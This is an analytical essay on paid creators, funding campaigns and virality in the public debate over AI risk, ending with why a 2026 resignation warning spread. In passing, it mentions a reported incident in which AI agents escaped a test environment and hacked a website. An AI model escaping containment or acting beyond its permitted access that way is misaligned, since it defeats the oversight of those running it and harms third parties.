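Which unit is better depends on how quickly each additional minute of watching loses value. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long discussion. Abramovitch said he might agree, but that he would choose the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. His answer makes an hour worth between 17 and 25 times as much as two minutes, rather than the 30 times the formula assumes. Dickens thinks additional minutes lose value much faster, with total value perhaps growing as the logarithm of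 the minutes watched, which would make an hour worth only about six times as much as two minutes.

Abramovitch asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video less than a minute long. Matt Brooks, another commenter, replied that hardly anyone acts because of a half-hour video either. He thinks clips are valuable mainly because they introduce the subject to people who have never heard of it, and their feeds then show them more. This is plausible, since feeds select videos based on what people watch, but if someone enjoys videos about AI disaster, their feed could also show them worse ones.

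Spartz argues that what advertisers pay already shows that short videos influence viewers less than long ones. He says that a view of a long video earns 10 to 100 times as much as a view of a short one, and that short-form creators struggle to get their followers to buy anything or join a group. But long videos have room for more ads, and a low price mainly shows that clips sell few products. A clip could still convince someone that AI threatens their job, even if that person buys nothing.

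Trazzi reports that 15.5% of the 1.4 million viewers of his most viewed TikTok (about 217,000) watched to the end, and about 11,000 followed his account. He points out that most of his watch time comes from clips between one and four minutes long, so his audience isn't just glancing at them. Following an account suggests interest, but fewer than 1% of viewers followed him, and he chose his best result.

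Spartz makes long videos and Trazzi was posting clips, so each was defending the format he had chosen. Neither had measured what viewers believed before and after watching. The experiments on learning from short videos weren't about AI, so they don't settle the question either.

### Whether audiences reward accuracy

If inaccurate creators lost their audiences, the pursuit of attention would do less harm. UNESCO's *Behind the Screens* (2024) is the most widely quoted evidence that many creators don't worry much about accuracy. The United Nations agency commissioned a survey of 500 people in 45 countries who regularly post content and have at least 1,000 followers, and 62% of them did not verify information before sharing it. UN Geneva's *2/3 of digital content creators do not fact-check, UNESCO survey reveals* (2024) gives 63% in its text and rounds up to two thirds in its headline.

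About half of the creators, 49%, described habits that involved no checking at all. This group comprises the 33.5% who shared content if they trusted its source and the 15.8% who shared what they found entertaining or useful. The 62% also includes the 13.2% who said they checked only news. Another 36.9% said they checked facts. People may exaggerate how careful they are in surveys.

About 42% of the creators said they judged an online source's credibility mainly by its likes and views, while only 17% said they relied mainly on the evidence it presented. If creators who talk about AI do the same, a popular mistake will look credible to the people most able to repeat it. Each video that repeats the mistake then makes it more popular without adding any evidence, as in an informational cascade.

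However, the respondents weren't typical of people who make videos about AI. They came from a paid survey panel, 68% had fewer than 10,000 followers, and their most common subjects were fashion, travel, food and beauty, which often require little fact-checking. UNESCO also didn't compare creators' habits with the growth of their audiences, so its survey can't show whether careless creators gain followers faster.

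Researchers can test this more directly in finance, where share prices soon show whether advice was any good. In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) studied 72 million posts by more than 29,000 users of StockTwits, a social network for investors. They calculated how each person's tips performed after allowing for risk, then used a statistical model to separate skill from luck. They classed 28% of users as skilled, with tips that beat the expected return by up to 2.6% a month, and 17% as unskilled, with tips that made no difference to returns. The other 55% were "antiskilled", meaning their tips fell short of the expected return by 2.3% a month, more than chance would explain. The paper's 2023 version gave almost the same split, with 16% unskilled and 56% antiskilled.

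At that rate, someone who followed antiskilled advice for a year would end up about 24% behind. But the skilled users had fewer followers than the others. They posted less often, stayed neutral more often and tended to disagree with the crowd. The antiskilled users were persistently too optimistic and recommended shares that had recently risen. Kakhbod and colleagues point out that investors could have used these habits to identify the better advisers, but mostly didn't.

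The study doesn't prove that bad advice attracts followers. People may follow users who post often or share their views, and those users may happen to give worse advice. The sample also includes anyone who posted on StockTwits, whatever the size of their audience. In another study that Kakhbod and colleagues cite, 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, a site that selects what it publishes, predicted returns correctly. This suggests that editing or selection can improve the advice readers get.

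Investors on StockTwits lose their own money when they follow bad advice, and they can check a tip within months. If they don't reliably reward accuracy even there, audiences are probably less likely to reward it in forecasts about AI, which take much longer to check. The popular error on StockTwits was optimism, though, so the result gives no reason to expect that the most popular mistakes about AI will always be frightening ones.

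## Who pays creators to talk about AI

Platforms pay creators for any video that people watch, but sponsors and funders often want viewers to hear a particular message. Campaigners who fear AI, companies that build it and political groups with a stake in its regulation now pay creators. Their programmes differ in pay, control over the script and what viewers learn about the arrangement.

Funders can affect what people see even if they have no influence over the scripts. Suppose 100 creators each make one video about AI. Twenty of the creators are worried, 20 are dismissive and 60 are in between. A funder then pays each worried creator to make four more videos. Nobody has said anything they don't believe, but the share of videos from worried creators has risen from 20% to 56%.

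### Funders who want more warnings

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the race to build AI more capable than people, runs a fund for creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the fund had supported 30 projects since its launch in 2025, and that the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month. If it spent that much for a year on 30 projects, each would get $40,000 on average.

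The Future of Life Institute invites proposals for explainer series, daily news accounts, newsletters and podcasts through its fund, the *Digital Media Accelerator*. Since September 2026 the institute has given priority to three subjects: the industry's "race-to-replace" and the alternatives to it, harms and incidents that advanced AI has caused, and ways people could lose control of it. The application page mentions no script for creators to follow, but it describes AI companies as "recklessly racing", so a creator who thinks the danger is exaggerated is unlikely to apply or to be chosen. Creators must disclose the institute's support in a way that suits their platform, which leaves the wording and placement to them.

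ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, pays creators to reach more people than its own YouTube channel does. The channel's videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the popular science series SciShow got 1.8 million. ControlAI (2026) counts 14 videos made with creators between December 2024 and January 2026, and says the creators have more than 20 million subscribers in total. The group also briefs legislators.

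A blogger at fromjason.xyz objected that ControlAI had financed the SciShow episode and was also the organization that its presenter, Hank Green, recommended at the end. ControlAI's cause was the subject of the episode, whereas a mattress company that sponsors a science video usually has no stake in what the video says about science. The word "sponsored" covers both arrangements, so a viewer could easily miss the difference.

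Green told the Inquirer that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his channel with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of a book that predicts extinction. Green leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI evidently hadn't bought his opinion, but someone who saw only the sponsored episode might have misjudged what he thinks.

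The Frame Fellowship is an eight-week programme for about a dozen experienced creators. Fellows must devote 60% of what they post during the programme to AI's effects on society, but they choose their own conclusions. The topic can include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts about AI mainly in relation to jobs.

Plz Don't Kill Us, the Berkeley residency, required creators to post every day but didn't require them to mention AI. Part of its money came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups concerned with extinction from AI. The organizers gave creators a month's free rent and hoped to gain friends with large audiences. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," one organizer told *Transformer*. Disclosure rules don't fit this kind of support well, because there may never be a sponsored post to label. *Transformer*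 has its own connection to such programmes, since its publisher runs a fellowship that trains and funds journalists.

Some payments are much smaller. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) identified more than 100 people whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. One of them posed as a struggling young man near Dallas, and later said that he didn't live in Texas and that all of it was paid for. One of his videos got nearly 3 million views. At $30, that is about one cent per thousand views, compared with the $10 an advertiser might pay for a thousand impressions. Most such posts get far fewer views, so the average price per thousand must be higher. The article also reports that a similar campaign paid ordinary people to call for tighter regulation of AI.

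At least one well-known creator has publicly complained about an offer. In September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder released a YouTube video about an offer she had received, and Worrall publicized it in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (2026), on a blog best known for disputing climate science. The title, which is Hossenfelder's, describes payment for a conclusion. An offer to sponsor a video about AI risk that she could write as she liked would be much less troubling. The title isn't enough to tell which kind of offer it was, and accusing a funder is also a good way to attract clicks.

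### Industry money

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It favours rapid AI development and light regulation. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, the committee and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by the spring of 2026. The committee itself raised $25 million in the first quarter, all of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

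Unlike super PACs, Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, does not have to name its donors. Before the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group would spend at least $10 million on advertising within months, largely to promote federal regulation of AI in place of separate state laws.

Some of its money went to creators. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video that spread the group's message. SM4, the agency running the campaign, had invited Lorenz herself to take part, and several other creators confirmed the details. Long excerpts from her article appear in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight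 Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. At the 0.55 cents a view used earlier, a creator would need about 900,000 views on YouTube to earn $5,000 from ads.

Build American AI also supplied sample wording. One example begins, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", and then suggests that China could take American jobs and get personal data from the speaker's children. None of the safety programmes is known to control what creators say this closely, since the sample has them describe a personal discovery they may never have made. The industry's campaign also used fear about jobs and children to argue for building AI faster, so alarm about AI doesn't come only from people who want to slow it down.

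The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. A briefing document shows that Build American AI later wanted left-leaning political commentators, business figures and men who post about lifestyle. One mother told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important for America to lead in AI. She and another creator labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't say who paid for them. The Tech Oversight Project calls the campaign's posts "undisclosed" ads, which is slightly misleading for these two. Many viewers might still have cared that the payer was a group with ties to investors who support Donald Trump.

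By September 2026, Build American AI was also defending data centres. In *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, Ecarma (2026) quotes a post that calls them "job providers". Ecarma also says the group has reported cash reserves of $50 million, which are for all its work, not just for paying creators.

AI companies also pay creators for ordinary product promotion. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* described a growing effort to do this. A video of a parent using ChatGPT to plan meals makes no claim about AI risk, but enough such videos could make AI seem familiar and harmless. Viewers can at least guess who benefits, because the video shows the product.

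### Following the links on X

Investigators sometimes have to infer payment from technical traces. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Model Republic is not a neutral source, since it belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies and has also investigated Leading the Future.

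Its evidence begins with the links in the posts. Clicking one usually sent the reader first to an address at mycreator.studio, which recorded a code for the creator and the campaign, and then almost instantly to the article. Many of the final web addresses contained a tag that listed "urban_legend" as the source of the click. Urban Legend is a marketing company that pays influencers. In 2022, WIRED reported on an earlier set of the company's links, which also passed through mycreator.studio, and a creator who used them had confirmed working for the company.

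The evidence that Urban Legend ran the links is therefore strong, though the evidence that it paid people to share them is a little weaker. An archived copy of the company's software from December 2023 includes terms saying that creators "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations. An influencer who had shared more than 100 of the links also publicly invited others to sign up with Urban Legend as paid influencers. But Model Republic was right to write "likely" in its article, because it has no payment records and someone whose link nobody clicked may have earned nothing.

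Urban Legend's clients are the hardest to identify. One post, marked as an advertisement, mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. Several helped the chipmaker Nvidia by defending its sales to China or promoting its letter on open AI models. This doesn't prove that Nvidia paid for them, since an investor, a political ally or a publisher looking for readers might have wanted the same articles to spread. Urban Legend often works for clients with conflicting aims. It declined to comment.

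Model Republic found more than 8,000 posts with these links. Most were unrelated to AI, but at least two dozen campaigns concerned it. Their most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about chips and China. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI or supported safety measures.

Some of the articles may have been advertisements too. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored. An Upward News piece praising Nvidia's sales to China had no byline, and someone created the first Urban Legend link to it within two and a half hours of publication.

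Payment per click also gives creators a different incentive from a flat fee. A creator paid a flat $5,000 earns nothing extra by making the message more exciting. A creator paid per click shares the sponsor's interest in promoting the article and the platform's interest in exaggerating it, and the title of one article, "Woke AI Exposed", serves both interests.

Other campaigns use fake accounts instead of real influencers. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traces thousands of posts in favour of Nvidia and its leader to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. As with Urban Legend, identifying the contractor doesn't show who hired it.

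### What viewers have a right to know

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, expects people who endorse a product to disclose any connection with the seller that viewers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. These connections include payment, free products and family ties. The disclosure has to be hard to miss, so a creator who endorses something aloud in a video shouldn't disclose the connection only in the description, which many viewers never open.

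A post may be labeled as paid without naming the sponsor, which is the most useful fact. The Examination's *The food industry pays 'influencer' dietitians to shape your eating habits* describes a dietitian whose video referred to a "paid partner". When a viewer asked who it was, she named American Beverage, a soft drink trade group. In November 2023 the FTC's staff warned two trade groups, including American Beverage, and a dozen influencers about posts of this kind, partly because some of the posts didn't make clear who the sponsor was.

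The Instagram posts for Build American AI had the same gap, but it is less clear that the FTC could act on them, because its powers concern commerce. Its rules plainly cover a paid recommendation of ChatGPT, but a paid statement that America must beat China in AI doesn't obviously sell anything.

The rules are weaker still for political endorsements. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that no federal regulation requires creators to disclose payments for political support on social media, and that only a few states have such a rule. Even where officials investigate, creators may face no penalty. According to *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026), California's regulator investigated undisclosed posts by influencers whom Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid, then closed the case without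 fines. Election law will usually be even less likely to cover a video about AI policy that names no candidate.

Platforms can set stricter rules. TikTok bans paid political content in the United States, even if the creator discloses the payment. The ban may discourage some deals, but it also gives creators who accept one a reason to hide the payment, because disclosing it would show that they broke the rule.

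NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested how many creators would hide a payment. In October 2026 it invented a consultancy and emailed 60 American political influencers, offering $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate. It asked them not to disclose the payment. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports in its headline that 35% of the influencers agreed.

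Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) reports that 21 of the 60 influencers contacted, or 35%, expressed interest without objecting to the condition that they hide the payment. Five refused and two questioned the condition. If the remaining 32 never answered the email, 75% of those who replied were interested. NewsGuard then held 12 phone interviews, in which nine influencers (15% of the original 60) or their representatives confirmed that they would conceal the payment. One of the talent managers who spoke for three of the nine later disputed that the conversations amounted to an agreement. Nobody made a video or received any money.

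NewsGuard also matched each offer to the influencer's politics, so its test measured whether influencers would hide a payment, not whether they would say something false or unwelcome. One conservative creator in Missouri challenged the callers by phone and later posted a recording. Influencers with between 50,000 and 150,000 followers were the most receptive, but that could easily be chance, since the test split 60 people into three groups.

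The experiment wasn't about AI, and technology creators might be either more or less careful. But Build American AI's $5,000 was two and a half times NewsGuard's highest offer, so there is little reason to think that payments for messages about AI are too small to tempt creators.

### How payment may change a message

Some of the best evidence on what sponsored creators leave out comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Brooke Nickel and colleagues analyzed 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five medical tests, including full-body MRI scans, that can lead to unnecessary diagnosis and treatment in healthy people. About 87% of the posts mentioned benefits, 15% mentioned harms and 6% mentioned the danger of finding and treating something that would never have caused trouble. About 84% were promotional in tone, and 68% came from accounts with a financial interest in the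 subject.

We can't tell from the totals whether money made the posts one-sided. Accounts with a known financial interest wrote 68% of the posts in the sample, but 84% of all posts were promotional. Even if every post from those accounts was promotional, at least half of the remaining posts were too. People may promote a test because they like it, or because good news about health gets more attention. Companies also have good reason to choose partners who already like their products.

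A better test for AI would compare a creator's paid and unpaid videos on the same subject. For example, if Green's sponsored episode mentioned fewer objections than his unsponsored interviews, that would be some evidence that sponsorship has an effect, although scripts and interviews differ in other ways. The same comparison across a hundred creators on several sides of the debate would be more convincing.

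Researchers would need to look for omissions as well as falsehoods. A paid post can correctly say that a data centre will create jobs without mentioning what it might do to electricity bills. A paid warning can accurately report the median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction but leave out that many researchers put it far lower. Both would pass a fact-check and still leave viewers with a poor idea of the dispute.

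### Accusations of a manufactured movement

In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He meant a network of groups funded by wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of these groups. Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, mainly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and describes the movement as "a top down one".

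The $1 billion does come largely from a small group of donors, but it covers all efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research, so only some of it can have gone to publicity. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month through its fund for creators, and at that rate $1 billion would last more than 800 years.

Sacks also pointed to a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He took the gap as evidence that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion. But the same survey found similar optimism in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), and a campaign aimed at Americans is unlikely to explain Dutch opinion. China and the United States also differ in many ways besides how much their citizens have heard from effective altruists.

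Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organization (now called Coefficient Giving), replied that it sees enormous potential in AI as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected more specifically that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, while the billionaires worry about extinction. If donors had manufactured the public's fears, they would presumably have chosen the ones they care about most. The Seismic Foundation, a group concerned with AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships. But some of the newer programmes also fund videos about jobs, so Adelstein's argument may become less convincing.

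Andreessen made a similar charge when Plz Don't Kill Us opened for applications. He shared the link and called the "inner party" of AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own firm had just finished an eight-week bootcamp for content creators, and Leading the Future, which he finances, has an offshoot that doesn't name its donors. *Transformer* asked residents about the charge of astroturfing, and one said that the programme did fit the technical definition. Another thought the accusation missed the point, because artists have always needed resources and still succeed only if people connect with their work. That is a fair defence of love songs, but it works less well for videos about public policy, because viewers have more reason to care who provided the resources.

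The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says technology companies are also "buying off influencers" because public opinion is turning against them. Leading the Future's directors, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say they want national rules that create jobs and protect users, and they accuse "ideological groups" of spreading misinformation about AI.

At least one AI company also funds campaigning for AI safety. Public First Action, a non-profit that advocates AI safety and transparency, had more than $50 million in the spring of 2026. Its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave it $20 million. Like Build American AI, it doesn't have to name its other donors. Leading the Future's allies argue that the rules such groups want would favour Anthropic over its competitors.

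Accusations of foreign funding have gone furthest beyond the evidence. Kevin O'Leary, the main investor in a planned data centre in Utah, claimed in 2026 to have "irrefutable" evidence that organizers of protests against it were proxies for the Chinese government. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that he later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation lawsuit. The idea that China pays local activists has still become popular among technology investors, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

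In *OpenAI says fake accounts from China tried to turn Americans against data centers*, Moon (2026) covers a report by OpenAI on China-linked campaigns that used ChatGPT. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in discrediting their opponents, but it can also see how people use ChatGPT, which few others can. Even if its findings are right, fake accounts on social media don't show that anyone paid the people who protested in Utah.

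*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the US government also promotes AI, with memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability, thinks that money on both sides has polarized the field. She told the Inquirer that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

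Adelstein also said that the support of some wealthy people for a warning "isn't an argument against it". The same is true of reassuring messages about AI. Someone who learns that Build American AI paid for a video about China has good reason to wonder what it left out, but they would still have to look at the evidence to find out how close China is to overtaking the United States in AI.

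## Why one warning about AI spread and earlier ones did not

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. By 13 September the post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog. People more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings when they left AI companies, and comparing those warnings with his may help show what makes a warning spread.

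| | Position | Central claim | Evidence offered | Where it appeared | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Neural network pioneer, at Google | General AI may be much nearer than he had thought | His own change of mind | The New York Times | No comparable figure |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Joint head of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | His team had struggled to get computing power | X | 6.1 million views |
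| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of a safeguards research team at Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | General remarks about pressure at work | X | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Researcher on pretraining, the first stage of building a model | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | What colleagues believed and said in private | X | 169 million views in under five days |

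The view counts for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg. Hinton's warning was front-page news around the world, but newspapers don't publish view counts, so we can't say how much further Coxon's spread. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes Coxon's posts as "seen by 100 million people", but X counts views rather than people, so someone who sees a post on a phone and again on a laptop counts twice.

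The table rules out a few simple explanations. Coxon was the most junior of the four and offered less specific evidence than Leike, so a warning doesn't have to be detailed or come from someone senior to spread. Resigning from a leading AI company and explaining why on X doesn't guarantee that a warning will spread, because Leike and Sharma did the same.

### Plainer words and colleagues who agreed

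Coxon gave the plainest warning, that everyone might die by 2030. Leike complained about one company's priorities, and Sharma's letter mentioned bioweapons and other crises alongside AI. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the simplicity of Coxon's warning was crucial because "fear sells".

But people had described the danger just as plainly in the May 2023 statement on extinction. The headline experiments also give little reason to think wording alone could explain why Coxon's post got 28 times as many views as Leike's.

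Coxon's colleagues also agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive", and paddo thinks his support explains most of the warning's reach.

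The timing gives this explanation some support. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher's Apocalyptic Warning That AI May 'Kill Us All' Sends Chills* (Lambert and Gilmour, 2026) links to Coxon's and Hubinger's posts on X, and the number in each link encodes when the post was published. Hubinger responded 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. Nearly all of the 169 million views must therefore have come after his reply. But Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, had shared Coxon's post 17 minutes before that reply, so it was already reaching people outside the AI industry.

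Agreement from insiders hasn't always had this effect, either. paddo says that AI companies met earlier resignations with silence, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Far more insiders backed that letter than backed Coxon's thread, yet Lichtenberg counts it among the warnings that failed to get wide attention. The letter was also much milder than the thread, so perhaps a warning needs both frightening words and insiders who confirm them to spread.

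### A public that already disliked data centres

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against the AI industry before Coxon posted. When Hinton left Google, hardly anyone was arguing about data centres. By September 2026, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. In other polls, at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both welcomed data centres and then moved to restrict them.

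This could help explain why Coxon got more attention than Leike, but it explains less about the warnings in between. In three sets of polls, opinion turned in February and March 2026. Sharma resigned at that time, and his post got about a million views. The July letter came months after opinion had turned.

Disliking a data centre is also very different from fearing extinction. Someone angry about an electricity bill may be readier to believe the worst of AI companies, but may also suspect that talk of doomsday is a distraction. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026), a fierce critic of the technology industry, argues that the coverage drew attention away from the failure of American regulators.

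Other news may have mattered more. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, points to an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. That gave people a concrete example of AI out of control. On the day Coxon resigned, people on X were also discussing an OpenAI breakthrough on the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Josh of Arc (2026), in *What the Hell Happened This Week?*, describes reports that 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together for 88 hours. News like this probably makes a claim that AI will soon be superhuman sound more believable.

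### X's feed, large accounts and luck

X released new ranking code in May 2026, between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. If the new system concentrates attention on fewer posts, the most popular posts could get even more views. Researchers could test this by comparing each resignation post with the most viewed posts of the same month. A general rise in view counts is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because views would have had to increase 28-fold between Leike's post and Coxon's, and users would have noticed such an increase on their own posts.

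Sharma's post got about 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, or one for every 200 views. Coxon's had 164,000 by 13 September, or one for about every 1,030 views. Coxon's post therefore got roughly 33 times as many reposts and about five times as many views per repost. The extra views per repost could have come from X's recommendations, reposts by people with large followings, or links in news stories. The lower repost rate also counts against the idea that Coxon's words were unusually persuasive to each person who saw them, though posts that spread widely tend to reach people who care less about the subject and may repost less.

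Large accounts helped. The investor Bill Ackman, who supports Trump, followed Favreau in sharing the post a little over two hours after it appeared, and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu shared it within three hours. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. But famous people tend to share what is already spreading, so they may have shared the post partly because it was already popular. X's pay scheme also gave creators a reason to join in, but that incentive already existed when Sharma resigned.

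Some critics think the whole episode was planned, including Thorne (2026), who calls it an orchestrated launch in *The Birth of a Panic*, published by the conservative site PJ Media. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article about Coxon 18 minutes before his thread, according to paddo, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked campaign groups for help in advance, but calls this normal practice and thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected such a response. Hinton had also given his story to a newspaper, so advance arrangements with the press don't set Coxon apart.

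Luck could account for much of the rest. Suppose that every 1,000 views of a post lead to 900 more, through reposts and recommendations. Those 900 lead to another 810, and so on, until the total reaches 10,000. If every 1,000 views lead to 996 more instead, the total is 250,000. A roughly 11% increase in how readily people pass the post on multiplies its reach by 25, which is nearly the gap between Leike and Coxon. Small things like the hour of posting, or who happened to be online, might make that much difference.

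People had also issued many warnings. If each of five prominent warnings had a 5% chance of spreading widely, the chance that at least one would was about 23%. People would then look for what was special about the successful one and find something, because no two warnings are exactly alike.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Coxon's warning used plainer words, had stronger support from colleagues, met a more hostile public, appeared on a newer version of X's feed and was shared by more famous people. Any one of these differences could have been decisive, or several may have worked only in combination. The July letter suggests that neither a hostile public nor support from insiders was enough alone. X could narrow down the explanations further, since it can see how many views came before Hubinger's reply and how many came from recommendations.

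### The complaint that Coxon gave no evidence

Several journalists criticized Coxon for accusing two companies of irresponsibility without saying what they had done. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring warnings. Taylor Lorenz, who had exposed Build American AI's payments to creators, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon had revealed nothing that wasn't already public and so wasn't blowing the whistle on either company.

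Some coverage made Coxon's credentials sound stronger than they were. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a safety researcher, but he had worked on pretraining. Fortune's headline refers to three years "at the lab", but those years included his time at OpenAI. Bode says Coxon spent four months at Anthropic, while paddo cites a report that Coxon joined only in July.

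Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, defends Coxon's argument as more specific than most summaries of it. Coxon said that the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, not that it was fake. He also said that researchers carried on because they expected rivals to be worse, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. People can judge much of that argument without leaked documents, but to judge whether either company had been negligent, they would need to know what it had done.

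His colleagues' replies don't fill that gap. They confirm that Coxon accurately reported what many insiders believe, which matters because he had accused executives of sounding calmer in the press than in private. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", although he thought it was trying its best. But his 10% is a personal estimate. Colleagues who read the same arguments may share the same mistakes, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than three independent assessments. Lambert thinks many employees of these companies have lost touch with outside opinion. He considers extinction too unlikely to discuss, but takes the risk of AI-enabled disasters seriously.

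Anthropic said in its official statement that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by paddo). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that the industry had lied about the risks "for too long" and that "we need to slow down".

However, Amodei did not accept Coxon's suggestion that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued for slower progress but said this did not mean halting training. paddo sees this as a way to agree with a critic while keeping control. It could also be a sincere disagreement, since someone can believe AI is extremely dangerous and still think a ban would fail or leave less careful companies in the lead.

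Others doubted the motives behind the warnings. Axios notes that some people saw Hubinger's reply as marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. But a company would be unlikely to advertise by telling investors that it has no plan to control its future products. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can still overestimate or underestimate the risk from AI.

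### How quickly the attention faded

Daily views of Coxon's post peaked almost immediately. The post had passed 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September, less than two days after it appeared, an average of more than 75 million a day. Over the next two or three days it gained at most 19 million more, or fewer than 10 million a day.

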